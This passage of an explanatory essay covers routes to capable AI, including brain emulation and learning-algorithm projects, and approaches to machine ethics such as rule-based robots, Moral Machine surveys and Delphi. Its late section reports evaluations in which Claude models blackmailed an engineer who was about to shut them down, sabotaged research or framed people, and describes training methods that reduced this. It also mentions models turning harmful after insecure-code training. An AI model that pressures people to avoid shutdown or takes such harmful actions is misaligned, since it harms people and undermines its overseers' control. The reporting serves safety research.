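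Oak Lab has a target similar to Flourish's but no plan to map any neurons. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton argues that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years, so an agent built today only has to run on 2,000 watts. If memory keeps improving as slowly as it has, ten years may not be enough.

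### Bostrom's worry about partial success

Bostrom gave a reason to be wary of this research in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn a great deal about how brains work.
2. AI developers can use some of that knowledge long before anyone can emulate a whole brain.
3. So a push for emulation might first produce AI that borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying it faithfully.
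4. Such a machine could be more dangerous than an emulation, which would keep human motives, or than AI designed from principles its builders understand.

He adds that even a successful emulation might only postpone the problem. Someone would probably then build more capable artificial minds, so people would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

The comparison in the fourth step has become weaker because the AI that arrived first came from neither emulation nor well-understood principles, and researchers can't fully explain how language models work either. The second step also looks less likely now, since few of the methods behind recent AI came from neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, too few to have much effect on when AGI arrives unless they find something everyone else has missed.

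But Flourish intends to do what Bostrom feared, which is to map neurons, extract an algorithm and build AI from it. If it succeeds, its engineers might have the brain's way of learning without the drives that make most people care about one another. The worry therefore applies much more to a search for the brain's learning algorithm than to work on scanning and preserving tissue. A funder could respond by paying for research on those drives at the same time.

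An emulation would be more predictable than AI built without the brain only if the copy were good. Small doses of a drug can change a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might behave like someone who is drunk or ill. Engineers can at least test a language model millions of times before releasing it.

| Route | Cost | Date | Evidence so far | How predictable is the result? |
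|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI built without the brain | Very high for the strongest models, but shared among many users | Already useful; AGI possible within years | Strong in mathematics and software, weaker where judgement matters | Progress is fairly predictable, behaviour in new situations less so |
| New learning methods without brain measurements (Oak Lab) | Small teams so far | Five to ten years, by its founders' estimate | Early tests of the methods | Hard to say, because the agent keeps changing |
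| Adding selected brain-derived parts | Low | Now | Mixed; many parts add little | Much like the system that contains them |
| Finding the brain's learning algorithm (Flourish) | $500 million raised by one company | Unknown | No working system | Poor, unless builders also understand the brain's drives |
| Emulating a mouse | About $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | The 2030s or 2040s | Partial models of flies and worms | Researchers could check it against living mice |
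| Emulating a human | Tens of billions of dollars or more, plus tens of thousands of chips to run it | Late 2040s at the earliest | Large simulations with guessed wiring | Good for a faithful copy, poor for a flawed one |

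## Choosing an account of human ethics for a machine

A builder who has chosen a route to a capable machine still has to decide how the machine should treat people. Suppose a robot looks after a man with a weak heart. He has stopped taking his tablets and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. The robot could keep his secret, keep reminding him to take them, or phone her, and the builder needs a basis for choosing. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes similar conflicts in elder care between privacy, health, autonomy and the worries of relatives.

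### Three ways to depend on human ethics

People who say that a machine's ethics must come from human ethics could mean any of three things:

1. Nobody can specify a moral machine without some account of ethics.
2. A moral machine should reach its judgements the way people do.
3. Human judgement is the standard for testing a moral machine.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that engineers are good at well-specified tasks but that moral behaviour has no clear specification, so designers should at least consider whose values they are building in. According to Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, these are largely the values of the engineers or the companies they work for. Letting the machine learn doesn't avoid the problem, because trainers rely on an implicit moral theory when they decide what to reward, as *Do androids dream of being good people?*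 argues. It is hard to see how a team could build a moral machine without taking some position on ethics.

An account of ethics doesn't have to be a list of principles. In an exchange with Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy called principles "optional theory". He argued that juries can recognise negligence case by case, even though there are no general criteria for it. He wanted machines that choose as wise and virtuous people would, whether or not they follow principles.

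Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, whose argument comes later in this section, come closest to holding that a machine should reach its judgements the way people do. In *Moral mechanisms*, Davenport (2014) takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that moral behaviour is only about social well-being, whatever kind of agents make up the society, and that human biology need not restrict artificial agents. If he is right, a builder can use any method that leads to good decisions. The disagreement matters a lot to brain-based projects because, of the three claims, only the claim that machines should judge the way people do gives them a reason to copy the mechanisms behind moral judgement.

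The Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000, uses human behaviour as the standard. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. If the judge can pick out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. Its inventors saw that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly. A machine that behaved noticeably better than people would also fail. But a builder who rejects human judgement as the standard needs another one, and can no longer assume that a machine is wrong whenever it disagrees with people.

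### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

Wallach and Allen (2009) argue in *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, the epilogue to their book *Moral Machines*, that trying to build a moral machine exposes gaps in ethical theory. The book sorts the possible methods for building one into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down approach, programmers write down an ethical theory and the machine applies it. A utilitarian care robot would compare how much each action is likely to benefit everyone affected. It would have to limit how far ahead it looks, because if every situation can lead to ten others, looking 12 steps ahead means considering 10¹² possibilities. A Kantian robot would check whether everyone could act on its rule, but the result may depend on whether the rule is "keep a patient's secrets" or "hide a danger from a patient's family". Almost any new fact could also change what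 the robot should do, such as that a patient's daughter is also his doctor, and nobody can list all these facts in advance. Misselhorn doesn't think this rules out the approach, since principles can cover part of morality without covering all of it.

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or rewards, somewhat as a child does. This suits Dancy's view that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules. Misselhorn objects that it is hard to tell when such a machine has learned enough, predict what it will do, or reconstruct why it acted as it did, and she would restrict the approach to laboratories. Developers have not followed this advice, and her objections also apply to large language models, which learn much of their conduct from human text and from people's ratings of their answers.

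A hybrid starts with a framework of values and learns how to apply them. Developers might program the care robot never to lie and to consider health, privacy and autonomy, then let it learn how much weight this man gives to each of the three values. Misselhorn favours something like this for elder care, although she describes hybrids as still at an early stage.

The difficulties with top-down approaches led Allen and colleagues to ask whether ethical theories can guide people either. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

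1. A theory that guides action should tell an agent what to do, using the time and information the agent has.
2. When programmers try to implement the main theories, they find that principles conflict, give no answer or require endless calculation.
3. People have limited time and information too.
4. So these theories don't give people enough guidance.

A utilitarian could reply that utilitarianism is a standard for what makes an action right, not a method for deciding what to do, and that people may do better by following simple habits. This defence is fair, but a builder still has to find those habits. Allen later suggested that the main role of ethical theories may be to identify considerations, such as welfare or respect, for evaluating actions afterwards. On this view, a theory would be more useful for checking the care robot's decisions than for making them.

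### The case for using data on human moral thinking

In 2013 Bello and Bringsjord asked machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with data on how people think about morality. They gave roughly these reasons:

1. A machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, personhood and moral responsibility.
2. Philosophers do not agree about any of these and show no sign of doing so.
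3. There is little hope of a machine that always does the right thing according to some general theory and can also explain itself to the people it works with.
4. So builders should study the everyday concepts behind people's moral intuitions, and how those concepts depend on the way the mind works.

The point about explanation is convincing, because a care robot that phones the daughter has to justify this to the man in terms he recognises, such as promises and blame. But a machine can understand people's concepts without judging by them, just as a doctor can explain an illness in a patient's own words while diagnosing it in different ones. The lack of agreement among philosophers is a weaker reason, because non-philosophers disagree too, and a concept that everyone shares can still be confused.

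Allen and colleagues make a more modest case for psychology. Normal moral development may depend on having the right emotional reactions, so anyone who excludes psychology from machine ethics is taking a side on an open question. This justifies studying how people make moral judgments, but not assuming that a machine has to make them the same way.

### What trolley cases can and can't show

In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Overall, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case, and acceptance was higher in the switch case in every country.

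One person dies and five live in both cases, so people must be responding to something other than the number of deaths. The data don't show whether they should. Perhaps it is worse to use someone's body to stop the trolley than to kill someone as a side effect. Or perhaps the bystander should push, and people are too squeamish to say so. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the footbridge case, eventually concluded that the bystander shouldn't divert the trolley either.

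David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century: no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises that are only about what is. Consider this inference:

1. Most people judge that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley.
2. So a machine should treat pushing as worse.

An argument from people's moral judgements to how a machine should act needs another premise, and there are at least three candidates. People's judgements might usually be correct in cases like these. What is right might just be whatever people would judge to be right. Or a machine might have a duty to act in ways that the people around it can accept. The third premise is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require people to be right, but it gives the machine a less ambitious goal.

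Psychology can still give us reasons to trust a judgement less. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but about 60 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. If touching the man makes no moral difference, some of the reluctance to push him looks like a mistake. But the experiment can't show that this is so, and we have to decide it separately.

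### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls described a method for making such decisions, which he called reflective equilibrium. People compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, want to turn this into a procedure for machines, taking Marr's work on vision as their model. One of their examples is an algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients:

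1. Programmers start with a principle, such as helping as many patients as possible, and use the public's priorities to choose between equally good sets of matches.
2. Suppose the resulting algorithm favours patients in better general health.
3. Testing shows that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses.
4. The programmers change the principle or its weights, and test again.

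Reasoning this way is better than copying people's answers, because it can reject a popular judgement, but it doesn't remove the gap between "is" and "ought". A person reasoning this way alone starts from a moral judgement, such as "it is wrong to favour the rich". A survey supplies only the fact that many people think so, and the programmers have to decide how much that fact should count. Groups that start from different judgements may also reach different conclusions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a method for allocating kidneys that is meant to avoid errors from ignorance, confusion and bias. Ignorance is fairly easy to identify, but nobody can call a preference for younger patients a bias without first deciding whether age should matter.

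### Whether there are moral facts to find

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, explain what each view would allow a builder to attempt. A realist could hope to build a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral facts people have missed. It might avoid our tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. But its builders would have trouble checking its results. If it reported that keeping pets is wrong, they could only compare this with their other moral beliefs, which the machine was supposed to improve on.

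Frank and Klincewicz say that an anti-realist can expect a machine only to do what people do when they form moral judgements. This seems too strong, because someone who thinks morality depends on human attitudes could still want a machine to follow the attitudes people would have if they were better informed or more consistent. A realist could also choose to build a machine that copies people's actual judgements, if they think those judgements are the best evidence available about morality.

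Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgement requires motivation, which affects what a builder would have to copy. Internalists think that nobody really judges an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Psychopaths can often tell right from wrong without caring, so internalists say they don't make genuine moral judgements. If internalists are right, a machine needs motives as well as beliefs before it can judge, which may mean giving it something like human social drives. Externalists disagree, and their view is much easier to implement. Frank and Klincewicz suggest starting with the easier views, though they concede that ease can't make up for being wrong about morality.

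### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest attempt to collect moral judgements for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status, the number of people in each group, whether pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the victims were people or pets.

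The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* gives the number of participants as 1.3 million, while *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* gives it as more than three million by October 2017. The higher figure fits the number of decisions better, because 1.3 million people answering 13 scenarios once would have made only 17 million. Participants chose to take part, and most were young men with a college education, so the sample doesn't represent the world's population.

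The researchers measured how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival. For age, the difference was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time and the older group about 25 per cent. They also had strong preferences for sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. When the team grouped 130 countries by the pattern of their answers, three clusters appeared:

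| Cluster | Main members | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Many Asian countries, including Japan and Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some countries with French influence | Stronger preference for the young and for women, weaker preference for people over pets |

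Suppose a manufacturer sells cars in Japan and Brazil. If relativism is true, each society's dominant moral beliefs determine what is right for its members, and the cars should perhaps behave differently in the two countries. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if universalism is true, the same act must be right in both countries or wrong in both. The manufacturer can't learn from the survey which theory is correct.

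### Votes, bias and disagreement

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to treating ethics as whatever most people believe, since the history of slavery shows how wrong majorities can be. Defenders of the Moral Machine can answer that it was not meant as a vote on what is right. *How does the method change what we measure?* notes that such studies aren't meant as a blueprint for cars, and can show where intuition conflicts with theory or law. For instance, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age, although visitors to the Moral Machine website cared a great deal about age. But in 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues did turn the visitors' answers into a voting system. They used the answers to model individual voters, then combined the models' predictions to decide new cases.

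Votes are good evidence under some conditions. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. So combining judgements removes random mistakes but reinforces shared ones, and we can't tell from the count alone which kind a society is making.

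Experiments have found mistakes that many people share. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies, with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. People tended to save whichever person's point of view they took, the passenger's or the pedestrian's. A machine that learned from passengers would therefore copy their self-interest along with their ethics. Answers also depend on the options people are given. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that most people chose to have a car treat everyone equally when they could, an option the Moral Machine didn't offer.

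Disagreement causes a separate problem, even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three advisers agree that the care robot should phone the daughter if and only if the risk is serious and the man is too confused to decide for himself.

| | Is the risk serious? | Is he too confused to decide? | Should the robot phone her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
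| Social worker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A robot that followed the majority on every question would accept both reasons for phoning and still not phone. It could avoid this by following the majority only on the reasons or only on the action, but these give opposite results, so someone has to choose between them. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Experts could catch contradictions like this one, though Sparrow denies that anyone is an expert on ethics itself.

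### Sparrow's objection to moral machines

Sparrow also thinks that a machine with the best available principles would offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". In his main example, Adam has to decide how far doctors should go to save his father, who is in a coma. If they do less, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although there would be nothing wrong with using an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. He explains the difference roughly like this:

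1. Anyone competent can do a calculation for someone else, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, and so does any remorse.
2. Moral advice gets much of its weight from the life and character of the person who gives it.
3. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show whether its remorse was real.
4. So a machine can't have moral authority or make a moral decision of its own.

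*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the example. Adam can't decide and is running out of time, so he asks Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. He accepts that he is still responsible for the decision. Asking Hal does seem much less foolish. But Hal mainly helps Adam apply his own values, so the example doesn't show that a machine could have moral authority.

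Dancy's comments to Allen suggest a better reply. Wise people regret the duties they had to neglect, but Dancy thinks a machine doesn't need to, as long as it can choose the appropriate option. Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. His argument is therefore a good reason not to call the care robot wise or let it take the blame, but it doesn't mean we should stop trying to make it behave well. The argument may not apply to a faithful emulation of a person, which would remember a life and might feel remorse, though Sparrow doubts we would still call such a thing a machine.

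He concludes that designers or users are responsible for whatever their machines do. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, add that the use of AI should neither stop people from holding a human responsible nor lead them to blame someone who had no control. Misselhorn similarly thinks it would be unfair for a user to take on full responsibility by pressing a button when the programmers' algorithms largely determine what happens next.

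### Whether machines need a morality of their own

Misselhorn asks whether moral theories made for human social life suit machines or machines need different ones. She answers mostly by limiting the role of machines. They should promote human autonomy, should not make decisions about human life and death, and should always leave people with real responsibility. A robot that serves one person could follow that person's values, but a car on a public road should follow rules society has agreed on through law.

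Because of these limits, an act that might be acceptable for a person is sometimes wrong for a machine. A driver who swerves to save a child and hits an elderly man has made one terrible choice, but a law that made every car do the same would discriminate by age. Misselhorn also cites Bernard Williams's example of a husband who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who shouldn't need to consult a moral principle first. A rescue robot has no such personal ties, and people would expect it to be impartial. Human ethics already includes different duties for judges, parents and strangers, so it can include duties that suit the position of machines, and they don't need a new ethics.

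### The choices open to a builder

A builder can combine several of the following options. The care robot could follow the man's values on most matters, obey the law on medical privacy, and ask a nurse when his life is at risk. But the robot must recognise that it faces a moral problem before it can ask anyone, and the nurse may know only what the robot reports.

| Choice | What it commits the builder to | Does it need a model of human moral thinking? |
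|---|---|---|
| Encode one ethical theory | The theory is good enough for the job, and the machine can apply it in time | No |
| Predict what people would say | Agreement with people is the goal, even where they are biased, and someone decides which people count | Only of their answers |
| Correct people's judgements through reflective equilibrium | Someone has the authority to say which judgements are mistakes | It helps to find judgements that depend on irrelevant things |
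| Follow the user's values | The user is entitled to decide, and the choice doesn't seriously affect others | Only of that user's values |
| Follow laws and public rules | The process that made them was legitimate, and something else covers the gaps | No |
| Search for moral facts that people have missed | Moral realism, and a way to check the machine when it contradicts us | No |
| Reproduce the way people judge, perhaps including their motives | The human method matters in itself, or works better in new cases than the alternatives | Yes |
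| Leave moral decisions to a person | The machine can recognise them, and the person has enough time and independent information | Perhaps, to recognise them |

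## Building moral judgement from models of human moral thinking

Builders have tried several of these options. One early attempt was a real robot that had to decide what to do when a patient refused his medicine.

### A robot that weighs duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, Nao either accepts this or e-mails an overseer, usually a doctor. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons say that, as far as they know, theirs was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

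The principle balances the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. This follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought people have several duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one outweighs it. Every action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The robot compares two actions by subtracting one action's scores from the other's.

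Suppose a man refuses a heart tablet at 10 a.m. His doctor has told the robot that missing it could cause considerable harm (2) within eight hours, and would lose him some benefit (1) over the same time. Each hour therefore adds 2/8 = 0.25 to the harm-prevention score for notifying the doctor and takes 0.25 from the score for staying silent, so the gap between them grows by 0.5. The gap for benefit grows by half as much. Notifying the doctor also goes against the man's wishes. If that scores −1 for autonomy and staying silent scores +1, the gap is −2. In numbers, the robot's rule comes to this:

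notify if the autonomy gap ≥ −2, and either the harm gap ≥ 1 or the benefit gap ≥ 3

| Time | Harm gap | Benefit gap | Autonomy gap | Notify the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| 11 a.m. | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | No |
| Noon | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | Yes |

If the tablet were a vitamin that did some good but prevented no harm, the benefit gap could not exceed 2, and the robot would leave the man alone.

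The doctor estimates the harm and benefit, the programmers choose the scale, and ethicists provide the thresholds. A dilemma of this type, with three duties and two options, has 18 possible forms. The Andersons gave a learning program four of them, along with the answers they believed medical ethicists agreed on. The program started from the rule that any action beats any other, and narrowed it until it fitted the examples. The resulting rule also gave the agreed answer in the other 14 forms. It says that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The Andersons say that nobody had stated this principle before.

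The system recovered a sensible rule from four examples, but the 14 test cases were easy because they only recombine the same three scores. The harder moral task is turning a situation into scores. The doctor tells the robot nothing about why the man might refuse, although the original rule depends on his reasons. A fully autonomous refusal would make the autonomy gap −3, and the robot should then never override it, however great the harm. The robot also has no score for a promise, so it couldn't consider the man's request to keep his refusal from his daughter. Its designers could add a duty to keep promises, but they would need a new set of cases on which ethicists agree.

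### How LIDA would argue with itself

The Andersons' robot is given its options and duties at the start, whereas people often have to notice that a choice is a moral one. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, describe how LIDA, the cognitive architecture based on global workspace theory, could do this. They drew on William James, who in 1890 described a decision as a contest between ideas that come to mind for and against an action.

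In their main example, someone has expensive software at work and feels an urge to copy it onto a computer at home.

1. A small program called a proposer gets the idea of copying into the workspace. This starts a timer.
2. The idea of copying is linked in memory to stealing, so it calls up the rule against stealing. An objector brings "that would be stealing" into the workspace, which stops and resets the timer.
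3. A supporter brings in the thought that most of the use would be for work. The timer starts again, with a little less time on it.
4. Every idea weakens each time it enters the workspace, so the argument can't go on for ever.
5. If the timer runs out before another objection arrives, LIDA copies the software.

Each pass through the workspace takes about 0.3 seconds, and passes overlap, so LIDA could run five to ten a second. Feelings supply the motives. Each has a positive or negative value, and makes the ideas and actions linked to it more or less likely to win. If the same objection to copying unlicensed software keeps succeeding, LIDA can learn a rule against copying it, with bad feelings attached, that stops the proposal from coming up.

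Most of this existed only as a design. An earlier program, IDA, did find new postings for American sailors, and parts of LIDA were running by 2010. But nobody had built the programs that would detect morally relevant facts, such as distress on someone's face. LIDA also had no model of other people's beliefs, and no process that could monitor a deliberation and end it when it had gone on long enough. Wallach and colleagues report no moral decision by a working LIDA agent, so there is no success rate to compare with those of other systems.

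The timer describes well how people give in to temptation, which makes it a doubtful thing to build into a machine. A strong desire can outlast a sound objection, and a deadline can force a decision before the objection is answered. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is "morally neutral" and might act on strong impulses without considering others. A builder could let some objections block an action outright, but would have to choose which ones without help from James's theory.

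### A grammar of harm

Wallach and colleagues think that many moral decisions use the same machinery as other decisions. Plebe's *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* makes a similar assumption at a lower level, and models moral behaviour with artificial versions of brain regions that handle emotion and value in general. The legal scholar John Mikhail instead thinks that people have a specialised system for moral judgement, which works rather like the unconscious grammar that lets them recognise a badly formed sentence.

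1. Put the events in order. The bystander pushes the man, his body stops the trolley, and five people live.
2. Mark the harms. Pushing someone without consent is battery, and this push also kills him.
3. Identify the goal, which is to save the five. Any harm on the path to that goal is a means, and any other harm is a side effect.
4. Apply the rules. Battery or killing as a means is forbidden. As a side effect it may be allowed, if the good outweighs it and there is no better option.

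In the switch case, the death of the man on the other track is a side effect, so the grammar allows the bystander to divert the trolley.

In 2007 Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tested this with a side track that loops back to the main one. In one version, a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley, so the plan depends on hitting him. In the other, a heavy object stops it and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. One person dies in both versions and nobody pushes anyone, but 56 per cent of people accepted diverting the trolley in the first and 72 per cent in the second. Most people who judged such pairs of cases differently couldn't give an adequate reason, as we would expect if the rule is unconscious. In the same study, 85 per cent accepted diverting the trolley in an ordinary switch case and only 12 per cent accepted pushing the man. The difference between a means and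 a side effect seems to explain only part of that larger gap.

If Mikhail is right, a programmer could write down a few rules that cover many new cases. The rule about side effects would also let a doctor relieve a dying patient's pain with a drug that might shorten his life. But the rules can give the wrong answer if the machine misdescribes the case. A machine that recorded the footbridge plan as "stop the trolley with a heavy weight", and the man's death as an unfortunate side effect, would classify pushing him as permissible.

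### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Joshua Greene explains the same judgements by a conflict between quick emotional reactions and slower reasoning about consequences. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) use these two systems to explain judgements about harm, and expect them to be part of a larger set. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) restates the division in terms of reinforcement learning, which makes it much easier to program. One system assigns value to actions based on past experience, and the other assigns value to the outcomes that a causal model predicts. They closely resemble the two strategies that people mix in the two-step task.

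Suppose a child gets a scolding worth −10 each time she pushes someone, and her learning rate is 0.2. The value of pushing starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards −10 each time:

0 → −2 → −3.6 → −4.9

Years later she stands on the footbridge. Saving five lives and losing one is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If this is added to the −4.9 she has learned to attach to pushing, then pushing the man is worth 4 − 4.9 = −0.9, so she refuses. Nobody has ever scolded her for pulling a switch, so diverting the trolley is worth the full 4.

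Cushman and colleagues found evidence for this in 2012. They asked people to simulate violent acts, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer. The participants knew they would hurt nobody, but their blood vessels tightened more than when they watched someone else do it or made similar nonviolent movements.

The theories make different predictions:

| Case | Moral grammar | Action values | Outcome values |
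|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | Allowed | Little resistance | Do it |
| Pushing the man by hand | Forbidden | Strong resistance | Do it |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | Forbidden | Less resistance | Do it |
| Hitting a false leg | Allowed | Some resistance | No objection |

Greene found that twice as many people approve of the trapdoor as of the push, which fits action values better than the grammar, while the looped track fits the grammar better. But Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, which reacts reflexively to the prospect of reward or punishment. She suggests that this system makes people stop thinking through a plan when they reach something bad. If the harm is a means, it comes before the benefit, so they may stop before counting the five lives. This would explain the looped track without a moral grammar.

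Relying on outcome values alone is risky for a machine. A care robot that relied only on them would deceive its patient whenever it predicted that deception would lead to a good result, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. A learned aversion to deceiving people would protect against such errors. But a learned aversion covers only the actions the machine has learned to avoid, so a robot punished in training for lying might have no aversion to altering a medical record.

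### Delphi

Both theories try to explain how people reach moral judgements. In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried to predict those judgements without such a theory. They collected 1.7 million examples of people's verdicts on everyday situations, mostly from paid workers in the United States, and trained a language model called Delphi on them. Anyone could type a situation into a website and receive a short answer such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude".

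Delphi could be sensitive to context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please the child as wrong. Human judges accepted 92.1 per cent of its answers on examples it hadn't been trained on, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger language model with no special moral training.

Those examples came from the same collection as the training data. Visitors to the website soon found worse mistakes. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Adding a pleasant purpose to a terrible act often changed its answer.

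The developers said that Delphi described what people think and shouldn't advise anyone. Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied that a system that calls actions right or wrong is making moral judgements whatever its makers intend, and that it presents the views of a particular group of workers as if they were everyone's. They have a point about the wording, because a purely descriptive system could have said that 80 per cent of the workers would call an action wrong, which would also have shown where the workers disagreed.

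The distinction also affects which answers count as failures. If most of the workers had shared a prejudice, Delphi would have described their views accurately by repeating it, but the advice would have been bad. Its answer about genocide was wrong even as a description, because hardly any of those workers would have agreed with it. Delphi's worst mistakes were of this kind. It had learned which words tend to go with approval, and in unusual sentences that was a poor guide even to what people think.

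### Examples, principles and reasons

Developers now train general language models to behave well in much longer exchanges, and to take actions as well as answer questions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's model Claude to do this. They tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail dilemma, Claude reads a company's e-mails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair.

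Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing. They then tried examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice. In a third approach, the AI faced no dilemma itself but gave thoughtful advice to a person who described a difficult situation of their own.

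| Extra training | Size, in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions, with the AI's reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | About 3 million | 19% |

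Training on the advice gave the most interesting result, because the advice resembles the tests least and the training needed a twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated checks. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests mostly improved results on those tests.

The researchers also taught the principles directly, using the constitution Anthropic has written for Claude, which sets out how it should behave and why. Before the usual training in conversation, they gave a model documents about this constitution and stories about AIs that act well. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent in one version of the test, although the documents and stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they have first studied different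 written principles. This suggests why examples alone work badly. A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits "respect people's privacy", "obey your employer" and "avoid getting caught", and the examples don't show the model which to learn.

It is less clear that the models learn reasons the way a person does. The examples with reasons also contained more text about honesty, rules and human oversight, and the study had no version with equally long but irrelevant reasons. Harmful choices fell even further when the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before each good response in training. Since that instruction gives the model no better reason to behave well, the result suggests that something other than learned reasons contributed to the drop.

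Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude's safety training had taken place in conversations, while the tests had it acting on its own with tools such as e-mail. Cushman's theory predicts a similar gap for a learner that relies on action values, since an aversion learned in one kind of action needn't extend to another. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. But harmful behaviour can also generalise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure computer code began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

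Training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests can leave it unreliable in other situations. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm. Builders should therefore prefer training that includes reasons and principles, but they shouldn't assume that a model that rarely misbehaves in known dilemmas will behave well in new ones.

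### Testing for more than the right answer

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the considerations that matter morally. Competence is better evidence of what a model will do next. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the team works, gives the example of an AI that helps allocate organs for transplant. Hospitals would need to know that it responds to medical need, and not to something that happened to correlate with need in its training data.

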